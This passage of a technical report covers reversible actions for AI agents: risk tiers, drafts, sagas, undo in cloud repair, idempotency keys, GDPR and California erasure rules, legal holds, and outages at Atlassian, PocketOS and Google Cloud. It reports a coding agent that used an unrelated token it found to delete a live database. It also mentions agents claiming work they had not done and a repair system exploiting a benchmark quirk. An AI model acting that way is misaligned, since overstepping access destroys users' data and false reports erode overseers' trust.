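| Delete | R4 if no copy exists | Trash or soft delete, with purging under a separate permission | A loss noticed after the retention window |
| Overwrite | R4 if no copy exists | A saved old version, or staging | Later edits to the same lines |
| Send | R4 | A draft or delayed sending | Anything the recipient has already read |
| Pay | R2 if refundable, R4 once final | A prepared payment that a person releases, or a refund afterwards | Fees and the time without the money |
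| Publish | R4 once outsiders have read it | A private preview | Copies and readers' memories |
| Revoke access | R3 | A temporary suspension, with a record of the old permissions | Work missed during the suspension |
| Rotate a key | R3 | A new key that works alongside the old one for a while | Misuse of the old key during the overlap |
| Disclose | R4 | None | Everything |

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one. If the agent disables the old key immediately, any program still using it stops working. Keeping both keys active for a while gives people time to find those programs, but if someone stole the old key, the thief can keep using it during that time. The right choice depends on why the user wanted the key rotated, which the agent may not know.

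Drafts are the most widely useful substitute for actions that reach other people. In miclchen's example, a recruiting agent spends one session drafting eight replies to candidates, tentatively scheduling three interviews, updating five records and writing a summary for the hiring manager. A person then reviews all 17 actions together. miclchen roughly estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions would take two to five minutes. That would be a small part of the time the agent saves, but the estimate assumes a well-designed screen and a reviewer who pays attention through the last item.

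Holding actions back can lead the agent to make mistakes. If it treats a held e-mail as sent, it may write a follow-up that refers to a message nobody has received. The harness can show the agent that the e-mail is waiting for approval, which complicates the agent's task, or let it continue as if the e-mail had been sent, in which case rejecting the draft may invalidate everything the agent did afterwards. Showing the agent that the e-mail is pending is probably safer, because it can then postpone the steps that depend on it.

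A delayed message goes out unless someone stops it, whereas a draft waits for approval. Gmail lets users take back a message for 30 seconds, according to miclchen. That helps a person who spots the wrong address just after clicking "Send", but it does little when nobody is watching the agent. A delay of several hours would be more useful, but only if the user gets a list of what is about to go out. Neither drafts nor delays work well for urgent messages, so the user has to decide whether speed is worth the risk.

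Disclosure has no reversible substitute, and it can happen through tools that appear only to read. An agent that has just read a private file can leak its contents by putting them in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat web requests as R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action, this rule would have stopped every attack for approval. Asking before every write would have caught 18 and missed the other 11 because it doesn't treat web requests as possible leaks.

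### Compensation and its limits

When an agent can't restore the earlier state, it may still be able to offset the effect of its action. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this called a saga. It splits a long job into steps, each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

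Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and finds that the conference is sold out. A saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The user ends up without a trip, which is acceptable, but may have paid a cancellation fee. Other people can also see the effects of the bookings before they are cancelled. If the agent briefly held the hotel's last room, another guest may have gone elsewhere, and cancelling doesn't reverse that.

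*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of agents that plan together. The models track which steps depend on each other and work out how to recover, which programmers would normally code by hand. Separate agents check the results. Chang and Geng report that models working alone often broke constraints linking several steps or failed to recover from disruptions, and that SagaLLM did significantly better. But these were planning problems, and with real bookings a compensating action devised by a model could itself be a mistake.

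Kang and colleagues included a simplified version of the idea behind SagaLLM in their customer-service tests. It beat the unprotected agent in seven of 18 combinations, one fewer than POLAR. They don't present it as a faithful copy of SagaLLM, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to improve these task scores with a safeguard than of how well SagaLLM works.

The strongest results come from cloud computing, where much of the system's state is easy to record. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Every action the agents take must have a corresponding undo. If an agent tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead, and STRATUS rejects destructive actions that it can't convert into reversible ones.

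STRATUS makes repairs in batches of up to 20 commands:

1. It records the current state and a severity score, which adds up active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. One agent runs the commands while no other agent may change anything.
3. If the score is no worse than before, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, it goes back through its list of actions and reverses them, starting with the latest.

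The score may get worse during a batch. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, installing a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the system to its earlier state, where the score was 15.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 repair problems using GPT-4o, and STRATUS solved nine (69.2%). It solved two (15.4%) when limited to one attempt per problem, and three (23.1%) when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Undo therefore helped the agents complete the work as well as limiting the damage. On another benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight cases it exploited the fact that the simulated faults disappeared after a restart, which many real faults wouldn't.

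Undoing a failed repair restores the system but doesn't reverse the effects on its users. If an agent shuts down a shop's website while trying a bad fix, undoing the fix doesn't bring back the customers who left during the outage. The severity score also doesn't count lost data, so a repair that damaged old records without triggering an alert would look like a success. Requiring every action to have an undo is supposed to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo remains difficult where other systems are involved.

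There is little evidence from live use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that run clouds.

Compensation also requires knowing whether the original action happened. If the connection to a payment service drops before the service confirms a charge, the agent can't tell whether the customer was charged. Trying again may charge the customer twice, and issuing a refund may refund a payment that never went through.

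*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 business tasks, using two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In runs where they had shown they could do the task, they succeeded 46.7% of the time after a lost confirmation. Simply retrying caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of all trials. Commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

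The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. Adding keys raised successful recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But only three of the 12 simulated services supported keys. In five tasks with no protection against duplicates, all 400 trials produced a duplicate, with or without a key. A harness can attach keys to every request, including refunds and cancellations, but it can't make a service check them. If the service doesn't, the harness should look up whether the first request succeeded before trying again.

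### Undoing a server after people have read their mail

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a mail server that let administrators undo their mistakes. The undo had to preserve work done after the mistake and account for what people outside the system had already seen. For example, if a misconfigured spam filter discards good messages all morning, restoring last night's snapshot would fix the filter but lose everything that arrived or changed since.

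Their system works in three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. It returns the whole server to an earlier snapshot, lets the administrator correct the filter, and then repeats everything that users and outside senders did in the meantime. It records requests before they reach the mail server, so the record contains what each person asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the faulty server did. The replay therefore sends the morning's mail through the corrected filter.

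The replay can change or remove messages that people have already read. To detect this, the system keeps a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the new result. If something a user saw is now different or missing, the system puts an explanation and an apology in their mailbox. It sends no notice about messages that have newly appeared, since extra mail doesn't surprise anyone.

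A user may also have acted on text that the replay has since changed. If they deleted a message because of that text, the deletion may no longer make sense. The system then typically cancels the deletion and notifies the user, who can delete the message again. When the system can't determine what the user would have wanted, it keeps the data.

Brown and Patterson used a delay to keep more of the server's mistakes reversible. Normally, a server that rejects a message soon sends the sender a failure notice. Delivering the message later during a replay could then cause confusion, because the sender may have phoned instead. Their server immediately sends a notice that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying. It then waits, typically for four hours, before sending the final failure notice. If the administrator fixes the problem within that time, the message arrives and nobody has to correct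 anything.

The system's overhead was moderate. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of records for 10,000 users. Replay ran at only 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic at peak load, so repeating a full day at that load would take about 18 hours. Brown and Patterson hadn't yet tested whether administrators used the system well.

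A harness could use the same method to undo an agent's mistake in a shared system. It would restore the state before the mistake, then reapply everyone else's changes without the agent's bad call. If a colleague had added a paragraph to a file on Tuesday, this would keep it, whereas restoring Monday's version would erase it. The method requires a record of other people's changes as well as the agent's, and most harnesses have access only to the agent's.

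Brown and Patterson explicitly did not address unsending e-mail on the internet. Their server could repair mailboxes because it controlled them. Once an agent's message reaches a server that someone else runs, the agent can only send a correction.

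## When data must really be erased

The safeguards described so far protect people by keeping data after someone has deleted it, but sometimes keeping it does harm. If Ana, the customer in the database example, asks the company to erase her details, a copy that staff can restore for 30 days doesn't meet her request, and the law may give her a right to have that copy destroyed.

### How deleted data can do harm

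People often delete data because it could hurt them. *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (Minaei, Mondal and Kate, 2022) mentions regret, embarrassment and changed relationships as reasons to remove old posts. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) describes malicious actors who hunt for deleted posts on a large scale, because deletion suggests that a post may be damaging. Someone who breaks into a company's systems might look in the trash first for the same reason.

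Outsiders can also legally demand deleted data. In the UK, for example, people can request information from public bodies. According to Out-Law's *Information stored in electronic recycle bins is held for purposes of FOI*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, considers that a public body still holds the files in its recycle bins and generally has to disclose them. If someone deliberately empties the bin, the body generally no longer holds the files, even if recovery is technically possible. If someone deleted a file by mistake and the body intends to recover it, the body still holds it. A recovery store for agents exists so that people can get data back, so its contents would probably count as held too.

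Another agent may also read the data and add Ana to a mailing list if its query doesn't filter out deleted rows. Leftover links are another problem. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Facebook's deletion system, gives the example of an entry that links a phone number to a deleted account and so may still show how to contact the account's owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes agent memory that the system rebuilds from a record nobody can edit. If the company erased Ana's details only from the memory, the next rebuild could bring them back.

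### The right to erasure in Europe

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, sets out the rules in its report on how organisations apply them, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds for erasure. The most common for a customer are probably that the company no longer needs the data, that the customer has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis, or that the customer objects to direct marketing. The others are unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase, and data collected from children for online services.

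Even with a valid ground, the organisation can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for one of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation or an official task;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work;
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The organisation has to erase the data "without undue delay" and respond to the person within one month, a deadline it can extend by two more months. Fines can reach €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fines the EDPB cites are much smaller. A Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a Dutch company had to pay €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

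In 2025, 32 authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure. They contacted nearly 8,000 organisations and received 764 responses. The results show where organisations have difficulty, but not how common each problem is, because many respondents took part voluntarily and most hadn't received an erasure request in the previous two years.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason, and others waited for the backups to expire. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups, but organisations still have no fixed number of days.

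Some organisations also confused erasure with closing an account. They let users delete a profile or app but kept the account and other data internally, which is a soft delete. Others replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion either.

### Data put "beyond use"

The UK has its own version of the GDPR with the same deadlines. According to the ICO's *Right to erasure*, the organisation must tell the person in its response whether it has erased the data or refused to.

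A valid erasure request covers backups as well as live systems. But the ICO accepts that data may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule, provided the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. This means holding the backup without using its data for any other purpose. The organisation must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the backup copy.

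The idea comes from older guidance, which set four conditions. As Gold (2012), in *New ICO guidance on deleting personal data*, summarises them, the organisation:

- cannot or will not use the data to make a decision about the person, or in any way that affects them;
- gives no other organisation access to it;
- protects it with appropriate security;
- commits to deleting it permanently if that becomes possible.

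The UK has since replaced the law behind this guidance, so the list isn't the current legal test. It still shows why an ordinary trash folder would probably fail. A trash folder is meant to bring data back into use. Its owner can also delete the contents permanently at any time, while the ICO's allowance is for systems that can't easily remove one person's data. The allowance is the regulator's interpretation, which a court could reject.

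### California's Delete Act

California's general privacy rules are more explicit about backups. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, a business may delay deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose.

California's Delete Act applies to data brokers, businesses that collect and sell information about people who didn't give it to them directly. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state platform called DROP. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, counted over 600 active brokers and 325,000 sign-ups in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (July 2026).

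Brokers have had to act on these requests since 1 August. According to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*, a broker must download the list of requests at least once every 45 days and report what it did with each one within 45 days of receiving it. A request that arrives just after a download could therefore take about 90 days. Missing a deadline can cost $200 per consumer per day.

The platform turns each person's details into hashes, and brokers compare these with hashes of their own records. If exactly one person matches, the broker deletes everything it isn't legally allowed to keep. If several people match the same identifier, it keeps the data but can no longer sell or share it. The law also requires the broker to keep a minimal list of identifiers as a tombstone, so that it can delete any data it later collects about the person.

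Early figures are weak evidence of whether brokers are complying. Clym, a compliance software vendor, relays a report that about 30% of registered brokers were processing requests in the first week. But brokers had up to 45 days for their first download, so the rest weren't necessarily late.

### Whether a 30-day window is legal

| Rules | What is settled | What is open to interpretation | Does a 30-day recovery window fit? |
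|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Erase without undue delay, respond within one month, with up to two more if needed | How much delay is "undue", especially for backups | Uncertain for live data, and hard to defend if staff can still use the data |
| UK GDPR | The same deadlines | The ICO's view that backups may wait if the data is beyond use | As in the EU for live data, probably yes for backups |
| California's general rules | Backups may wait until the business restores or uses them | Whether a trash folder counts as an archive or backup | Yes for real backups, doubtful for a trash folder |
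| California's Delete Act | Brokers process and report within 45 days of receiving a request | Whether a hidden copy may exist before the report | Probably, if the purge finishes before the broker reports the record as deleted |

In Europe, organisations must act on an erasure request without undue delay, even within the one-month deadline. If a company could have erased someone's data on the first day but waited 30 days only in case they changed their mind, a regulator might well call that undue delay. A few days to check that it has the right person's data would be easier to justify. The window also has to start when the request arrives. If the company moves the data to the trash in the fourth week, a 30-day window would run well past the deadline for responding.

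These limits apply to personal data that someone has a right to have erased. They don't stop a company from keeping a deleted product list or source code folder for a year, unless the files contain personal data.

### What people think "delete" does

Many users don't know what happens after they press delete. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues summarise interviews with Gmail and Facebook users that revealed widespread misconceptions and mistrust about how deletion works. Another study documented how people cope when they can't work out how to delete data from a web application. Interviews like these can show that the confusion exists but not how common it is. In the survey by Minaei and colleagues, participants felt that popular deletion mechanisms weren't very effective at hiding the fact that something had been deleted.

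The word "delete" is ambiguous for an agent in the same way. A user who says "delete my old messages" may want a tidier inbox or may want to destroy evidence of an affair. Recoverable deletion is the better default because the agent can still purge the messages later with approval. But the agent should say what it did, for example "I moved 212 messages to the trash, and they will be permanently deleted on 4 January", so that a user who wanted them destroyed immediately can ask for that.

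### A separate route for erasure

A company can support both recovery and erasure by keeping them separate. The ordinary delete call moves data to the trash, and a separate service accepts only approved erasure requests and erases one person's data at a time. The two shouldn't share permissions, because Atlassian's mass deletion in 2022 involved a permanent-delete mode that an ordinary script could reach.

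The erasure service must also search the trash. If an agent soft-deleted one of Ana's invoices last week, her request should end the invoice's retention window early. The service also needs a record of past requests outside the backups. The EDPB says organisations that can't change their backups should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system they restore.

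Erasure can go wrong too. The request may come from someone pretending to be Ana, or the company may have two customers with her name. A short recovery stage guards against this:

1. The service hides the data from staff, agents and searches immediately.
2. It keeps the data for a few days in a place where only the erasure team can restore it.
3. It purges the data from live systems.
4. The remaining backup copies expire on schedule.

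The company can then publish a maximum. If the hidden stage lasts *h* days, the purge takes up to *p* days and backups last *b* days, the last copy is gone after at most:

```
h + p + b days
7 + 1 + 30 = 38 days
```

Facebook's policy in 2020 allowed up to 90 days to complete a deletion, and the data could then remain in backups for up to 90 more. A few very large or obstructed deletions could take longer.

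The EDPB describes an organisation with a similar hidden stage. When the retention period for a person's data ends, a tool collects the data from all systems, moves it where employees can't reach it and erases it a month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution and lists a similar method among its best practices. But the organisation does this on a schedule, so the example doesn't show that a month's delay is acceptable when a person has asked for erasure.

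### Destroying the key

Erasing one person's data from a backup is hard because a single file may contain data from thousands of people. A company can instead encrypt the data before backing it up, then destroy the key when the data must be erased. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including any the company has lost track of.

Facebook's recovery copies worked this way. Its storage systems made their own backups of everything, which would have kept the copies longer than the 90 days that the policy allowed. Facebook therefore encrypted each copy, changed the key every day, and held each key only in memory for 90 days. For a photo that someone deletes on 1 March, the process would look like this:

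| Date | What happens | Can Facebook restore the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The system encrypts a recovery copy with that day's key and deletes the photo | Yes |
| 2 March | New copies get a new key, and the old key stays in memory | Yes |
| 15 March | A storage system backs up the encrypted copy | Yes |
| 30 May | The system discards the key from 1 March | No |
| After 30 May | The encrypted copy may still exist in backups | No |

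The key must never end up in a backup, which is presumably why Facebook kept it in memory. The scheme also doesn't erase unencrypted copies in search indexes or an agent's notes.

A daily key covers everyone's deletions from that day, so Facebook couldn't erase one person's copies early by destroying it. A separate key for each person would allow that, but the company would have to manage millions of keys, and losing one by mistake would destroy that person's data. Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure probably depends on whether anyone could still link what remains to the person, as a company that kept a spare key could.

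### How Facebook checked that deletion was complete

Erasing a person's data is also difficult because it is spread across many linked records. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe how Facebook handled this with DELF, a system that ran deletions on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's dating service. Developers had to label every type of link between records with what should happen when someone deletes the record it starts from:

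- "Deep" deletes the linked record too. Deleting an account deletes the photos its owner created.
- "Shallow" deletes only the link. Deleting a photo doesn't delete the account of the person who posted it.
- "Refcount" deletes the linked record once nothing else links to it.

Mislabeling a link can leave data that should be erased or erase data that should be kept. If an account's link to its photos is labeled shallow, the photos survive after the owner deletes the account. If a comment's link to a photo is labeled deep, someone could destroy another person's photo by attaching it to a comment and then deleting the comment.

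When a user deletes something, DELF first hides the main record. It then follows the links, saves an encrypted recovery copy of each record and deletes the original. It keeps trying if a storage system fails, and alerts engineers to deletions that get stuck. About 12 billion deletions finished on one day in July 2019, and 99.99999% of them had taken 90 days or less.

DELF also checks for mistakes. It rejects any new type of record that has no route to deletion, unless a developer cites a documented privacy or legal decision to keep it. It looks for patterns in links already in use. For example, if a type of link always appears at the same moment as the record it points to, the two probably belong together and the link should be labeled "deep". It also scans samples of stored data for references to records that no longer exist.

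Developers needed the help. For a few months in 2019, Instagram developers could add certain links without a label, and they remembered to handle deletion for only 14 of 70. When Facebook required labels, an expert reviewer judged 97.6% of them correct, but at Facebook's size that still left about two wrong labels a day. Over about a year, the scans found 3,266 links that nobody had set up for deletion. One would have kept the private messages of people who deleted their dating accounts, but Facebook fixed it before the dating service launched.

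The pattern checks found the right label for about three quarters of 4,000 link types, and 95% of the labels they suggested were correct. These figures are approximate because the researchers treated the developers' own labels as the correct answers. Facebook employees wrote the paper about their own system, and it covers mistakes but not sabotage.

The recovery copies helped in most of the 21 accidental deletions that the researchers examined from 2019. The table compares three of these with an incident from 2018, when engineers had to rebuild the data from ordinary backups:

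| What was deleted by mistake | When Facebook found out | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of videos (2018, backups only) | After 100 days | Took 70 days and more than ten teams, with some data lost |
| About 100 million records of users' devices | The same day | Took 12 hours and two engineers |
| About 17,000 Instagram photos | Within 10 days | Took about 10 days and two engineers |
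| Videos that a bug had wrongly selected | After two years | Significant data loss |

Both losses occurred because Facebook found the mistake too late. A company that promises to erase data within a fixed time can't keep extending its retention window, which is the usual fix, so it has to find mistakes faster, for instance by alerting someone when an agent deletes far more records than usual.

### Legal holds

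A legal hold is an instruction to preserve data that may be needed for a lawsuit or investigation. Nobody may purge the data while the hold is in force. If someone requests its erasure, the GDPR's exception for legal claims can allow the organisation to refuse. The ICO gives the example of a healthcare provider that keeps a former patient's records because its insurer requires them in case of a claim.

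A hold should cover only the data that the case needs. The EDPB found that some organisations applied the exceptions automatically, without assessing each request. When an organisation lawfully refuses to erase data, the EDPB expects it to keep protecting that data, for example by restricting its use or moving it to a separate system. If Ana is suing over one invoice, the company has no reason to keep her browsing history or let the marketing team use her address.

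A hold also has to stop every automatic process that would destroy the data, including retention timers, lifecycle rules and key rotation. With daily keys like Facebook's, keeping one key for Ana's case would also keep the data everyone else deleted that day recoverable. It would be better to decrypt her record and move it to a separate store before the key expires.

The erasure service should check for legal holds itself, because an agent may not know about a lawsuit or may lose the instruction during a long session. The service could reasonably let an agent place a temporary hold when it finds a possible dispute, since a person can lift the hold later. Only a person should be able to release a hold, because the next scheduled purge could then destroy the evidence.

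### An agent receives an erasure request

Suppose Ana writes to the company's customer-service agent on 1 March and asks it to delete everything the company has on her. Under the ICO's guidance, this is a valid erasure request, because a request can be verbal or written, can go to any part of the organisation and doesn't have to mention the law. If the agent only closes her account and replies "Done", the company has missed a legal request without knowing it.

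The agent should log the request and its 1 April deadline. If there is real doubt about who sent it, the agent can ask for only the information it needs to confirm her identity. It can then search the company's systems and prepare a list of her records. The list should identify them by number, since copying their contents would create more personal data to erase.

| What the agent finds | What it proposes | Who decides |
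|---|---|---|
| Account and contact details | Erase, except what the company needs to collect the unpaid invoice | Erasure team |
| Invoice 101, €400 unpaid | Keep with restricted access for a possible legal claim | Legal staff |
| Invoice 102, a soft-deleted duplicate | Purge, unless accounting law requires a copy | Legal staff |
| Profile at an outside mailing company | Erase, and tell the company to do the same | Erasure team |
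| Chat history and the agent's own notes | Erase, with any summaries made from them | Erasure team |
| Backups | Put beyond use until they expire | Erasure team |

The agent can search for the data and draft the messages, but a person has to resolve any doubt about Ana's identity, make any decision to refuse part of the request, and give the final approval. The ICO's *Disposal and deletion*, a guide to what its auditors expect, tells organisations to obtain and log management approval before deleting records. Human approval also protects against an attacker who sends the agent a convincing request to erase another customer's data.

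On 5 March, a staff member approves the list. The erasure service hides Ana's data, then purges it from the live systems on 12 March. Backups last 30 days, so the last copy will expire by 11 April. The agent then drafts a reply to Ana explaining what the company erased, why it is keeping the unpaid invoice and when the backups will expire. Because the company has refused part of her request, it must also tell her in the reply that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

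An agent's statement that it has finished isn't proof. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents sometimes claimed to have done work that they hadn't. An empty search result isn't proof either, since deleted entries can remain intact in a database's files. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and lists systems that automatically generate records of deletion as a best practice. For Ana's request, such a record would contain:

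- the request number, the dates and the name of the person who approved it;
- the number of records purged from each system, as reported by that system;
- the items that the company kept, with the legal reason and a date for reviewing each one;
- confirmation from the mailing company;
- the date on which the last backup expires;
- any deletion that failed, which the ICO expects organisations to report as an incident.

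The record should identify Ana only as far as the company needs to prove compliance and keep her data from returning. Outside checks can supplement the record. California, for example, plans independent audits of data brokers' deletions every three years, starting in January 2028, according to Clym.

The company can also test the whole process. The EDPB notes that some organisations send their staff fake requests to see whether they follow the procedure. To test an agent, the company could add a fictitious customer with a unique code to every system and ask the agent to erase that customer. After the published maximum has passed, it could search the raw files and a restored backup for the code.

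## How defaults decide whether a mistake can be undone

An organisation that handles erasure requests needs a way to delete data permanently. Atlassian, an Australian company that makes the workplace software Jira and Confluence, had also given that ability to an ordinary maintenance script. On 5 April 2022 the script deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, and Atlassian took until 18 April to restore them all.

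### Atlassian's script with two modes

Atlassian had bought an app called Insight, built its features into one of its own products, and wanted to remove the old standalone version from customers' sites. According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), the team requesting the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app on each site. The deletion script called an API that accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether it was an app or a site.

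The script also had two deletion modes. Sri Viswanath, Atlassian's chief technology officer, said that one marked data for deletion but kept it recoverable, while the other deleted it permanently for compliance reasons (TechRadar, 2022). He said the script ran in the wrong mode with the wrong list. Atlassian's full review describes the wrong list but doesn't mention the mode. If Viswanath was right, the recoverable mode would presumably have made the error much easier to reverse.

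Atlassian's usual checks didn't catch the incorrect list of identifiers. Reviewers looked at which part of the API the script called and how, but not at the identifiers. A test run couldn't reveal the problem because those identifiers didn't exist in the test system. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 live sites without trouble, but only because it had collected the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding that made the next list wrong.

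A customer reported a problem eight minutes into the main run. If the script worked at an even pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had nearly 600 to go. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard workflow, and staff didn't link the customer's report to the script until the script had finished. A pause after the first few dozen sites could have saved most of the remaining sites.

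Atlassian had good backups, and most customers lost no more than five minutes of data, but restoring the deleted sites was slow. Atlassian could restore a single site or move every customer to a new environment, but it had never automated restoring hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were still using. The script had also deleted site administrators' contact details and the web addresses that the support form required, so many customers couldn't submit a normal support request and Atlassian didn't know whom to call.

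Staff used two methods to restore the sites:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Create a new site and move the old data into it | Re-create the old site's records |
| Identifiers | New ones, so staff had to update data that contained the old ones | The old ones |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours for a batch of sites | About 12 hours for a site |
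| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |

Keeping the old identifiers removed more than half of the original steps, including coordinating with every outside company whose apps a site used. The identifiers alone don't explain the drop from 48 hours to 12, because the first figure is for a batch and the second for a single site, and Atlassian was also automating the work as it went. Still, Atlassian estimated that the first method would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. Midway through, each customer's restoration was taking four to five days from start to finish, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

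Atlassian then decided that all customer data must go through a soft delete before permanent deletion. Staff must test restoration before running a soft delete on live data, and must try new deletion jobs on Atlassian's own sites first. In a later update, Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services that can delete sites. It then announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, during which administrators can ask for it back. Suspension has an advantage over quietly hiding data because users can't open the site, so they are likely to complain while it still exists.

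Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, a help page updated in July 2026, explains that customers can restore a product within 14 days unless they have followed a separate process for immediate deletion. However, the checklist at the top of the page describes deletion as irreversible. An agent that read only the checklist would be more careful than necessary, while one that read only about the 14 days might use the immediate process and expect to be able to undo it.

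### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and is a customer of the hosting company Railway. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it had a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data.

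The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent made a single API call, `volumeDelete`, and Crane says the database was gone in nine seconds. The agent later said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's account, this explanation is weak evidence of what led to the call.

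The next day, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to pick up cars that PocketOS had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Businesses that had signed up after that backup was made were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to restore it. Railway introduced that grace period in August 2025 because deleted volumes had until then been permanently lost (Railway, 2025). However, the API still deleted volumes immediately, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

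Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer reported losing data through the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described using it to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the documented 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

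Crane wrote his post before Railway had recovered the data, and the two accounts differ on several points:

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Looked unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite for disasters |
| Access token | Nobody could limit what a token was allowed to do | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup page didn't make the choice clear |
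| The API call | Deleted live data with no confirmation | Bypassed protections that Railway had built elsewhere |
| Recovery | No clear answer after more than 30 hours | All data recovered |

Crane accepts that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his 27 April message relaying the news from Railway's chief executive, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. A usable copy had therefore survived the deletion, but Crane couldn't see or restore it himself. Alexey Grigorev was in the same position when AWS found a snapshot that was missing from his account.

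Both accounts are partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But Crane needed a token that could manage domains without being able to delete volumes, and the list includes no ordinary token like that. Only the option for outside apps acting on a user's behalf has permissions for particular actions.

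Railway has since changed the default so that API deletions have the same 48-hour window as dashboard deletions, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too. Railway justifies the change partly by arguing that a human hesitates before a bad command while an agent just calls the next tool. That may be true on average, but people needed the same protection, since antjanlaban describes making the deletion personally.

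### A blank field at Google Cloud

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted part of the computing infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members, according to Capital Brief. A joint statement published by UniSuper (2024) attributed the deletion to an unprecedented sequence of events. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) gives a simpler cause.

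In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper and left one field blank. Nobody knew that the system would then default to a fixed one-year term. When the year ended, the system automatically deleted the private cloud. Google normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no notice.

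The deletion didn't affect the backups UniSuper had in Google's separate storage service. Google says these backups and third-party backup software sped up the recovery, which still took several days of round-the-clock work. Google has since retired the internal tool, corrected the automatic deletion, and checked its other private clouds for the same fault.

This error would have been very hard for a person to catch, because the staff who left the field blank saw nothing wrong and the damage came a year later, when nobody was deleting anything. A harness that checked for delete commands would also have missed it. An agent that sets up a cloud service or storage bucket fills in dozens of such fields, and any of them could contain an expiry date.

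### What a working default needs

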